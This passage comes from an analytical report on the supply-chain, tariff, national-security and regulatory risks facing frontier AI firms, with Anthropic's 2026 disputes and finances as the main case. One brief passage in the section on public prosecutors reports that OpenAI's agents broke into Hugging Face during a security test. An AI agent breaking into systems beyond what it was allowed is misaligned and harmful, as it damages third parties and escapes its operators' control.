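If the result is zero or less, the factory never stops. A small share of world supply can therefore matter more than a large one if buyers cannot store or replace the product.

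The cause of an interruption also affects who suffers and how it ends. A government can aim a cut-off at one country and lift it in a day once it gets what it wants. An earthquake or accident hurts whoever buys from the damaged plant until engineers repair it. In a plain shortage, the goods go to whoever pays most until new factories open. Frontier AI firms then do relatively well, since they can usually outbid makers of phones and cars.

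### How exposed each input is

| Input | Main supply | Who or what could stop it | How long stocks last | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chipmaking | TSMC, about 90%, mostly in Taiwan | A Chinese blockade or attack, an earthquake, a power failure | Almost no spare AI chips | Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American plants, which need years to expand |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | The Dutch government, or the American one through American parts | Installed machines run as long as spare parts last | None |
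| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | War in Korea, or South Korean export limits | Weeks | The other two suppliers, if they have capacity |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | The same events as for chipmaking | None, though unpackaged chips keep well | Intel, Amkor and ASE, after redesign and testing |
| Refined rare earths | China, over 90% | The Chinese government | Varies, often months | Small refineries elsewhere, and recycling |
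| Gallium | China, 99% | The Chinese government | Months or longer, because the metal keeps well | Recovery at aluminium refineries elsewhere |
| Helium | United States and Canada 46%, Qatar about a third | War in the Gulf, or export limits | Six weeks to six months | None in most uses, but factories can recycle it |

Taiwan appears in the table twice, and the overlap makes the dependence on it worse. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Memory also depends on Taiwan, because SK Hynix uses TSMC to make the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks and Micron has large memory plants on the island.

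China could stop the Taiwanese factories without attacking them by cutting off Taiwan's energy imports. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, gets almost half its electricity from natural gas and can store less than two weeks' supply of it. Ordinary disruptions have done little damage by comparison. For example, TSMC put its losses from an earthquake in January 2025 at about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million) and was back at full production within days.

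Losing ASML would do harm more slowly. Chipmakers could keep using the EUV machines they have, so a stop in deliveries would mainly prevent them from expanding, though a lack of spare parts and repairs would become a problem later. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but under American pressure it did not renew the licence in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. The lack of EUV machines is a main reason that Chinese foundries lag in advanced chips. The US government also has direct influence, because ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego.

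Chipmakers need only small amounts of the minerals. Factory machines contain rare-earth magnets, and coatings containing yttrium, also a rare earth, protect the machines from hot gas. Lasers for optical cables and some power electronics use gallium. The processors themselves are mostly silicon, so a shortage would affect AI firms through the equipment around the processors or the machines that make them.

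### China's mineral controls

China put gallium and germanium under export licensing in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

China's October 2025 export controls were the most directly related to AI. They covered five more rare earths and required licences for some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. China also said it would review case by case exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with military potential. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares the controls' reach abroad with that of American semiconductor controls.

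Beijing paused these controls for a year after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, so American buyers can't be sure of supply after that date. The ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Global Rift reports that the April 2025 licensing requirements for seven rare earths also remain in force.

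The rare-earth controls affected carmakers first. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. Gallium prices outside China more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and yttrium prices rose more than tenfold in 2025 alone. There is no public sign that either price increase caused a shortage of AI processors. The October 2025 controls might have caused one, but the pause began before most of them took effect.

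Buyers have had time to prepare. Several countries plan to recover gallium at aluminium refineries, including a project in Western Australia designed to produce about 100 tonnes a year, or roughly a tenth of world supply. China's rare-earth refining will take longer to replace because China also makes much of the equipment. Short extensions suit Beijing's bargaining position, but each one gives buyers another reason to finish these projects.

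### Nexperia and the car factories

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of cheap, simple chips, showed how one government's measure can lead to others. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the US Entity List. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block the company's decisions, citing poor management and the risk that technology would leave Europe.

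On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. About 70% of the company's finished chips came from China, and carmakers had few in stock. Honda stopped work at a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began allowing civilian exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the company's Dutch and Chinese operations kept disputing supplies.

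The dispute did not noticeably affect AI firms, because most of Nexperia's products go into cars. But AI servers also contain many cheap parts that control power, and a missing part worth a few cents can delay a machine worth millions of dollars. Firms and officials who watch only the most advanced chips could miss this risk.

### Helium and the war with Iran

Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers, among other things. The president of the American chipmaker Polar said that 40–50% of the machines in a chip factory use the gas, and warned that all of the factory's equipment would have to stop without it (凤凰网, *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍*, 2026). A physicist told Marketplace that neon, another non-reactive gas, might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

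Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium at Ras Laffan, which is also the largest liquefied natural gas plant. Qatar halted production there on 2 March 2026 after Iranian drone attacks, and two days later told customers that it could not fulfil its contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out.

Other governments then made the loss worse by protecting their own supplies. Russia restricted helium exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned them on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). The United States had no public reserve to draw on because it had sold its reserve in 2024.

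Estimates of how long chipmakers' helium stocks would last vary widely. A consultant cited by Tom's Hardware said chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply, while Firstpost reported that, according to suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix had enough for four to six months. Firstpost also put Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at about 30%, whereas Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare gas imports in 2025. The second figure includes gases other than helium, so Taiwan's dependence on Qatari helium remains uncertain.

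Recycling makes even the higher figure manageable for the largest foundry. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*. At 85%, it has to buy 15 units for every 100 it uses. If 88% of those came from Qatar, losing them all would leave it short of:

15 × 0.88 ≈ 13 units in every 100

TSMC could cover a gap of that size from stocks while it looked for other sellers, and chipmakers soon found them. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmakers in all three had avoided broad disruptions to production by the end of that month, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026).

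The spot price of helium had tripled by October, 凤凰网 reported. Some production had resumed, but Qatar had said a full recovery would take at least three years. As with gallium, the price alone hardly matters to an AI firm. The shock affected AI firms' suppliers but had no clear effect on the firms' computing power. However, it has given the US government influence over another input.

The war's effect on energy could have been worse. Taiwan bought more than a quarter of its liquefied gas from Qatar before the war, and Ras Laffan's closure forced it to compete for cargoes from elsewhere. But TSMC's revenue still rose to about $38.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the closure, from about $30 billion a year earlier, based on TrendForce's market figures. Higher prices account for some of the increase, but TSMC probably would not have had such a result if it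 had been short of power or helium for weeks. American data centres were less exposed because they run largely on domestic energy.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory shortage arose because AI firms and cloud companies ordered more than the three large memory makers could produce, not because of any government's actions. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each extra AI processor leaves less capacity for making phone and computer memory. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already bought its whole output for 2026. In January 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise 55–60% in one quarter.

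AI firms helped to cause this shortage and mostly outbid others in it. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply data centres. Higher prices still reached AI firms. If memory makes up two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components, and components make up a quarter of its selling price, a 30% rise in memory prices adds:

0.30 × ⅔ × ¼ = 5% of the selling price

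A chip designer with high profit margins could absorb that increase or pass it on to customers, but the limit on quantity is harder to deal with. New memory factories take two years or more to build, so the shortage is unlikely to end quickly unless demand falls.

### What American tariffs add

A tariff raises the price of an input without cutting off supply. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips under section 232, a law that lets the President tax imports on national-security grounds. The tariff followed a Commerce Department investigation described in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that it covers a narrow set of products not meant for use in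 the United States. The government uses it to tax Nvidia's H200 chips on their way to China.

Chips for American data centres are exempt from the tariff. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that, largely because of this exemption, the United States paid little or no tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units it imported in the first half of 2026. The exemption covers only data centres above 100 megawatts, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), so it favours large operators over small ones.

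The exemption may not last. A review that could end it was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (*Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, Law360).

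In November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) proposed further tariffs on 14 economies under section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. The proposed rates include 15% for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, 18% for Malaysia and Thailand, and 20% for China (China Money Network, *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners*, 2026). USTR has not yet ruled on Mexico, where manufacturers assemble many of the servers that American data centres buy.

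| Tariff | Rate | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on American data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232, some advanced chips | 25% | In force | Exempt above 100 megawatts |
| Section 232, broader chip tariff | Not set | Planned | Depends on who gets an exemption |
| Section 301, Taiwan | 15%, or up to 25% under a fallback | Proposed, with hearings from 25 January 2027 | Servers, switches and chips exempt, but not most power and cooling parts |

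The proposed US tariff on Taiwanese goods would exempt complete servers but tax power supplies, batteries and fans that arrive separately (羅, 2026, *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*). A buyer could therefore avoid much of the tariff by importing finished racks, which would discourage assembly in the United States.

CCIA, which represents technology companies and opposes the tariffs, calculated that a 25% tariff on all chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building a data centre. That implies that chips and servers make up about 62% of the cost. On a $10 billion data centre, the tariff would come to:

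$10 billion × 0.156 = $1.56 billion

The proposed tariff on Taiwanese parts would cost far less. If separately shipped power and cooling parts from Taiwan made up 2% of the same budget, a 15% tariff would add $30 million. Chip tariffs are therefore a minor expense for the largest AI firms as long as the government keeps the exemption.

CCIA argues that tariffs aimed at overproduction make no sense for AI equipment, which is in short supply. The long list of exempt products suggests that American officials partly agree. In *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, Gundermann (2026) also doubts that the tariffs would reduce overproduction in other industries.

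### A three-month halt in Taiwan

In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power had been doubling about every seven months. Consider a firm with a more modest plan. It has computing power equal to a million H100s and intends to double that every nine months. After t months it plans to have:

1,000,000 × 2^(t ÷ 9)

After a year, that is about 2.52 million. Now suppose that Taiwan's chip factories stop for three months, starting today. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

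- 90% of the firm's new computing power depends on Taiwan, in line with Akimitsu's estimate of TSMC's share of advanced packaging.
- Chips already on their way keep arriving for two months, so the gap in deliveries runs from month 2 to month 5.
- The firm has no spare chips, cannot find another supplier within the year and keeps its usual share of what Taiwan produces.
- TSMC does not make up the lost output later, but otherwise expands as planned.

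Between months 2 and 5 the firm planned to add about 303,000 H100s' worth of computing power. It loses 90% of that, or 273,000. The final result depends heavily on how the factories restart:

| Restart | Computing power after a year | Shortfall | Time behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full output at once | 2.25 million | 11% | 1.5 months |
| Half output for three months, then full | 2.08 million | 18% | 2.5 months |
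| Unfinished chips ruined, and new ones take four months | 1.77 million | 30% | 4.6 months |

If the doubling time were seven months instead of nine, the middle result would change only slightly, to a shortfall of 19%. A sudden loss of power could plausibly cause the last case, because an advanced chip spends months in the factory and a wafer can spoil if the process stops at the wrong moment.

In every case the firm ends the year with far more computing power than it had at the start, because the chips it already has keep working. It could keep serving customers but might have to postpone its next large training run. Rents for existing chips would probably rise, which would hurt a firm that rents on short contracts and help one that owns its chips.

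A blockade or war might last much longer than three months, and could destroy factories that take years to rebuild. If no Taiwanese chips arrived between month 2 and the end of the year, the firm would finish the year with the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s, roughly half its plan. It could also lose customers and investors because of damage to the world economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output.

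## Do national-security measures threaten firms more than ordinary regulators?

The claim that security powers are the greater danger to a frontier AI firm rests on five premises:

1. National-security measures come with less notice.
2. They strike things that a firm cannot run without.
3. Courts defer to them more.
4. Their worst sanction is a halt, whereas a regulator's is a fine.
5. Their use is harder to predict.

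Even if all five were true, the conclusion would not necessarily follow, because the harm a firm should expect also depends on how likely a measure is and how long it lasts. For example, a regulator that needs three years to win a case can still cost a firm more money than a national-security order that ends after three weeks.

| Instrument | Who decides | Notice | Court review | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
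| Export licence requirement by letter | Commerce Department | Hours | Only claims that officials broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers | Worldwide halt to the affected sales |
| Entity List | Committee of several departments | None required | The same | Loss of American-controlled supplies |
| Supply-chain designation under § 4713 | Head of an agency | 30 days, which the agency can postpone | D.C. Circuit only | Exclusion from the agency's supply chain |
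| RAISE Act and SB 53 | State attorney general, through a court | Duties published months ahead | Trial and appeal | Fines of $1 million to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply before a fine | EU courts, which can change the fine | 3% of world revenue, or withdrawal of the model in the EU |
| FTC consumer-protection case | FTC, then a judge | Usually months of investigation | Appeal | Deletion of a model, or limits on its use |
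| Copyright suit | Judge or jury | Usually years of litigation | Appeal | Up to $150,000 per work, and destruction of copies |

### How much notice a firm gets

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 order on its models, and BIS applied its November rule to new chip shipments on the day it published the text. Legislators have given firms much longer. California's governor signed SB 53 about three months before its duties began. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027, roughly a year after the governor signed it. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission could not fine them for another year after that.

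That comparison exaggerates the difference because it is between emergency orders and statutes. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply with most of its terms, but some ordinary regulators can act in a day. In March 2023, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, longer than the order on Anthropic lasted. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026, after users used it to make sexual images of real people.

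But each of those decisions applied in a single country, whereas one letter from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline everywhere. American regulators also need a judge to stop a product at once. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The premise about notice is therefore sound for American firms at home but weaker for firms that sell in many countries.

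### What each authority can cut off

Export controls have taken advanced chips from Chinese developers and a large market from Nvidia, but they have not taken chips from any American developer. The June order removed Anthropic's best model but not its older ones. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic took effect quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. But the Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year on average, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for its latest quarter.

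Ordinary law can also affect things a developer needs. Copyright and privacy law apply to its training data, and competition law applies to its partnerships. In November 2024, the Justice Department proposed in its case over Google's search monopoly that Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but it dropped the proposal in March 2025. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny. These companies provide much of Anthropic's money and computing power, so a competition case could affect both.

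A competition authority usually changes the terms of a deal but leaves the supplier free to sell, whereas an export official can forbid the sale. The premise that national-security measures are the greater threat fits Chinese developers well, because they have already faced such bans. For American developers, the premise relies on a power that the government has used once against a product and never against their chips.

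### Why courts can do less about export controls

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal court can set aside most agencies' decisions as arbitrary, for example if the agency ignored important evidence.

The Export Control Reform Act exempts the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking (553), hearings (554 to 557) and court review (701 to 706), so a firm cannot ask a judge to decide whether BIS weighed the evidence reasonably. The exemption suits decisions that rely on secret intelligence or must take effect before a shipment leaves, but it also covers decisions that involve neither secrecy nor urgency.

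A firm can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or did something the statute plainly forbids, but such claims seldom succeed. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, challenged its place on the Entity List, arguing that Congress had not authorised listings over forced labour. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers.

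The act does require a hearing in one situation, when BIS seeks to impose a civil penalty for a violation. BIS must first notify the firm and give it an opportunity for a hearing on the record. A firm therefore has more procedural protection when BIS fines it $300,000 than when BIS stops it from selling its main product.

Courts review other security measures more fully, and the government sometimes loses. In March 2021, the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block its designation as a Chinese military company, made under a law with no exemption from ordinary review. The Pentagon withdrew the label two months later. Anthropic challenged designations under two different statutes, winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington. The Supreme Court, however, unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and gave substantial weight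 to the government's security judgements.

Courts are tougher on ordinary regulators than on national-security agencies. Since 2024, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The FTC sued to break up Meta in December 2020 and lost in November 2025, and Meta never had to change its structure in the meantime. The evidence therefore supports the premise that courts defer more on national security, but much of the difference comes from what Congress allows judges to examine, and less from judges' own attitudes to security. A firm also needs a ruling in time, and Anthropic's models returned before any court had decided whether the order was lawful.

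### Fines, bills and halts

The new AI laws have small fines for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute:

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
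|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026, with no known fine |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of annual world revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | Without undue delay | Commission able to fine since August 2026, with no known fine |

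The European figure, a maximum fine of about $2 billion, is based on annual revenue of $68 billion, which is four times the latest quarter's revenue. The law uses revenue from the previous financial year, so Anthropic's maximum fine in 2026 is lower.

A halt can easily cost more than a state fine. If a restriction costs the firm 1% of its sales for one day, it loses $1.85 million, nearly twice the RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation. The comparison with the EU is closer. A halt that lasts *d* days and costs a fraction *f* of sales exceeds a 3% fine when:

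f × d ÷ 365 > 0.03, so f × d > 11

A total halt in sales passes that point after 11 days, and an order that cut sales by 20% would have to last 55 days. June's order lasted 18 days, so it would have had to cut the firm's sales by about 61%. It cannot have come near that, because it covered two models that had just gone on sale.

Halts can also come from outside security law. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. The FTC has made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, including the photo app Everalbum's facial-recognition software in 2021. *The New York Times*, in its 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, asked for the destruction of models that incorporated its articles.

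#### The suit to stop frontier development

The broadest attempt to use ordinary law came on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could destroy humanity. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also accuses the companies of spreading the means to make biological weapons.

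The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and self-improving systems. No court had ruled and no defendant had replied by 13 November.

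A complete win for the plaintiffs would be worse for the firms than any national-security measure so far, because it would stop five competitors at once and last indefinitely. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. It helps the plaintiffs that California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet that test by diverting staff time to fight the practice. They must then persuade a judge that existing law forbids work that Congress and the state legislature have chosen to regulate lightly or not at all. A full freeze seems unlikely, though a judge could order something narrower, such as testing before release.

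#### Public prosecutors and investigators

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken in during a security test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A state government has more resources than a nonprofit, and it is suing over an event that has already happened. Financial penalties can also grow quickly. In general, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be:

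1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

Courts have wide discretion over the amount and often award far less than the maximum.

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that Anthropic had warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC had not announced charges. If an investigation ends in a settlement, the agency can supervise a company's conduct for 20 years, far longer than any export order on a model has lasted.

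#### The copyright bill

Meta, then called Facebook, paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle an FTC case over its users' privacy. The largest known payment over the training of AI models arose from copyright. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books could be lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The case covered about 480,000 works, and US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work if the infringement is wilful:

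480,000 × $750 = $360 million

480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion

Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book, which was more than its revenue of $1.4 billion that quarter. The terms let it pay in instalments, including $450 million within 12 months of the court's preliminary approval that September and another $450 million within 24 months. By the first of those deadlines, Anthropic's revenue had grown so much that $450 million was less than three days' sales.

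A jury verdict near the maximum would have been many times Anthropic's annual revenue at the time and could have bankrupted it. At least in theory, then, an ordinary lawsuit came closer to destroying a frontier AI firm than any security measure has. But Anthropic had months to prepare its defence and could remove the threat by paying to settle. A firm can't count on money to lift an export order, even if it has the $146.6 billion in cash and credit that Nolan attributes to Anthropic.

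The premise about halts should be narrower, because both kinds of authority can stop a firm's business. Security officials can do so before they argue about the evidence, whereas an American regulator or private plaintiff generally has to convince a judge first.

### Whether a firm can predict the next measure

Security measures often change soon after officials impose them, which supports the premise about unpredictability and also gives critics their best objection. A restriction that disappears in weeks may do little lasting damage. The record depends on the target:

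| Measure | Main target | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on advanced chips, October 2022 | Chinese buyers | In force and wider, though easier for the H200 since January 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory controls, December 2024 | Chinese chipmakers and developers | In force |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Most foreign buyers | Dropped after four months |
| Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Nvidia | Government promised licences after three months |
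| Trump's order and the § 3252 designation, 2026 | Anthropic | Judge blocked them within weeks, and later ruled against them |
| § 4713 designation, March 2026 | Anthropic | In force |
| Order on two models, June 2026 | Anthropic | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Limits on renting chips, November 2026 | Chinese developers and their data centres | In force, open for comment |

The measures that have lasted mostly limit Chinese access to computing power. Measures against American companies have usually ended or shrunk; the main exception is the § 4713 designation. American companies can sue, offer officials a settlement and point to their government customers, while Chinese developers can do little of this and few American politicians gain anything by defending them.

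Firms do not recover every loss when the government reverses a measure. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on its H20 chip before the government changed its mind. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune that standoffs like the one over Anthropic's models tend to end quickly but recur. If so, customers have to consider the next shutdown even after one ends, and may pay for a second supplier.

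A firm can follow a bill through committees or a lawsuit through its hearings and estimate the possible outcomes, but it gets no similar warning of a confidential letter. Ordinary law is still hard to predict. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed another, SB 53, a year later. Nobody knew before 2025 whether American judges would accept training on copyrighted books.

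Politics can make both national-security powers and ordinary regulation less predictable. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its positions on AI safety. The company said officials might open investigations, enforce rules selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and its staff worse in visa decisions. Ordinary agencies handle some of those matters. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, which reduced the commission's independence from the White House. The gap in predictability is therefore smaller than it would be under a president who left regulators alone.

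### What Anthropic's revenue shows

Anthropic is the best test of the argument because it has faced exclusion, an export order, a federal investigation and a large copyright claim in little more than a year. Its revenue rose about twelvefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026:

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
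| January to March 2026 | about $4.8 billion | |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | 47% |

The first-quarter figure is derived from the growth rate that Nolan gives for the second quarter. Growth was fastest in the spring, when the designation was already in force and the government restricted the two models. The measures therefore did not cripple the company, but they may still have cost it a lot of revenue, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned without them.

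Anthropic told the court in March that it could lose multiple billions of dollars in 2026, and MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* noted that the company wanted relief quickly. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year came to about $33.4 billion. If it lost $2 billion over that time, it would otherwise have earned $35.4 billion:

2 ÷ 35.4 ≈ 5.6%

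A 5.6% shortfall would be impossible to see in the revenue of a company growing this fast. Revenue figures can be used to rule out a collapse, but not to distinguish a $50 million loss from a $2 billion one.

The third-quarter slowdown has several possible commercial explanations, though it could also be a delayed effect. Large companies take months to choose a supplier, so a customer that lost confidence in March might not affect sales until summer. On the commercial side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to a weak period for Anthropic's models, customers' dislike of several releases, a strong new competitor from OpenAI and possibly the season. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. The company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and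 also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

The dispute may have helped sales to consumers. Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation, according to an article by Barbara Booth that LightSource carried. Free downloads bring in little money, but some of those users probably bought subscriptions or recommended Claude at work. The net effect on revenue could therefore be smaller than the loss of the defence contracts alone.

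Anthropic's costs make it more vulnerable to a long halt than its growth implies. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, compared with $68 billion in annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate, so the company needs to keep growing to pay for it. An 18-day order hardly affects that plan, but a six-month order on its best model could lead investors and lenders to doubt the company's ability to pay.

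### What firms tell investors

Nolan found that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus are about risks. In it, Anthropic tells investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the President's order and the Pentagon's designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The fight with the Pentagon could also hurt Anthropic's reputation, whatever the courts decide. Some customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or insist on extra protection in their contracts.

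According to Zhou's (2026) summary in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warns in its filing that export restrictions on models could return, last longer or cover more models. Anthropic also disclosed that its compliance had sometimes failed, that it had voluntarily reported violations, and that outsiders had got around its controls. These admissions matter more than the general warnings because BIS can use past violations as a reason for closer scrutiny or a penalty.

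Some companies outside Anthropic's dispute with the government have listed it as a risk in their own filings. Figma, which makes design software, built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. It told investors in May 2026 that Anthropic's continued designation could hurt those sales if Figma could not find a suitable replacement for Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

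The risks a company warns investors about can materialise without ruining it, as happened to the chip designer Cerebras. In a September 2024 filing, Cerebras told investors that it earned most of its revenue from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and needed US export licences to deliver systems there. A government review of G42's investment in Cerebras then helped delay Cerebras's share sale. Officials cleared the investment in March 2025, and Cerebras raised more than $1 billion privately later that year.

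These warnings are weak evidence of how likely or serious a threat is. A company that sells shares can be liable to investors if its prospectus omits an important risk, but it faces almost no penalty for including an unlikely one, so lawyers include as many risks as they can. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to describe material risks but not to estimate probabilities or losses. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn about policy changes. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate.

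The length of a risk disclosure doesn't show how important the risk is, either. Anthropic's prospectus discusses human extinction, a war over Taiwan and the reputation of its chief executive. It lists the Pentagon case, export controls, the FTC inquiry and antitrust scrutiny without identifying which would cost the most, so it doesn't support either side of the argument.

Anthropic spoke of billions of dollars in court, where it needed to show serious harm, but told investors in its prospectus only that it *may* suffer material losses. The two statements are consistent, and cautious language is normal in a prospectus. But a company that had already measured a loss of several billion dollars would have strong legal reasons to disclose it to prospective shareholders. The prospectus is better evidence about past events, such as the compliance failures, than about future ones.

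### Why the answer depends on the firm

Ordinary law has so far imposed larger known costs on American model developers than security powers have, but security powers pose a greater risk of suddenly halting their business. The balance varies by developer. OpenAI faces California's suit, the FTC inquiry and several copyright cases, but no publicly known order like the one that switched off Anthropic's models. On that record, OpenAI has more to fear from ordinary regulators and plaintiffs. Anthropic has at least as much reason to worry about security officials, partly because it has already refused them something they wanted. Google also has to defend its search and advertising businesses against competition authorities, and the European Commission fined it €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September 2025.

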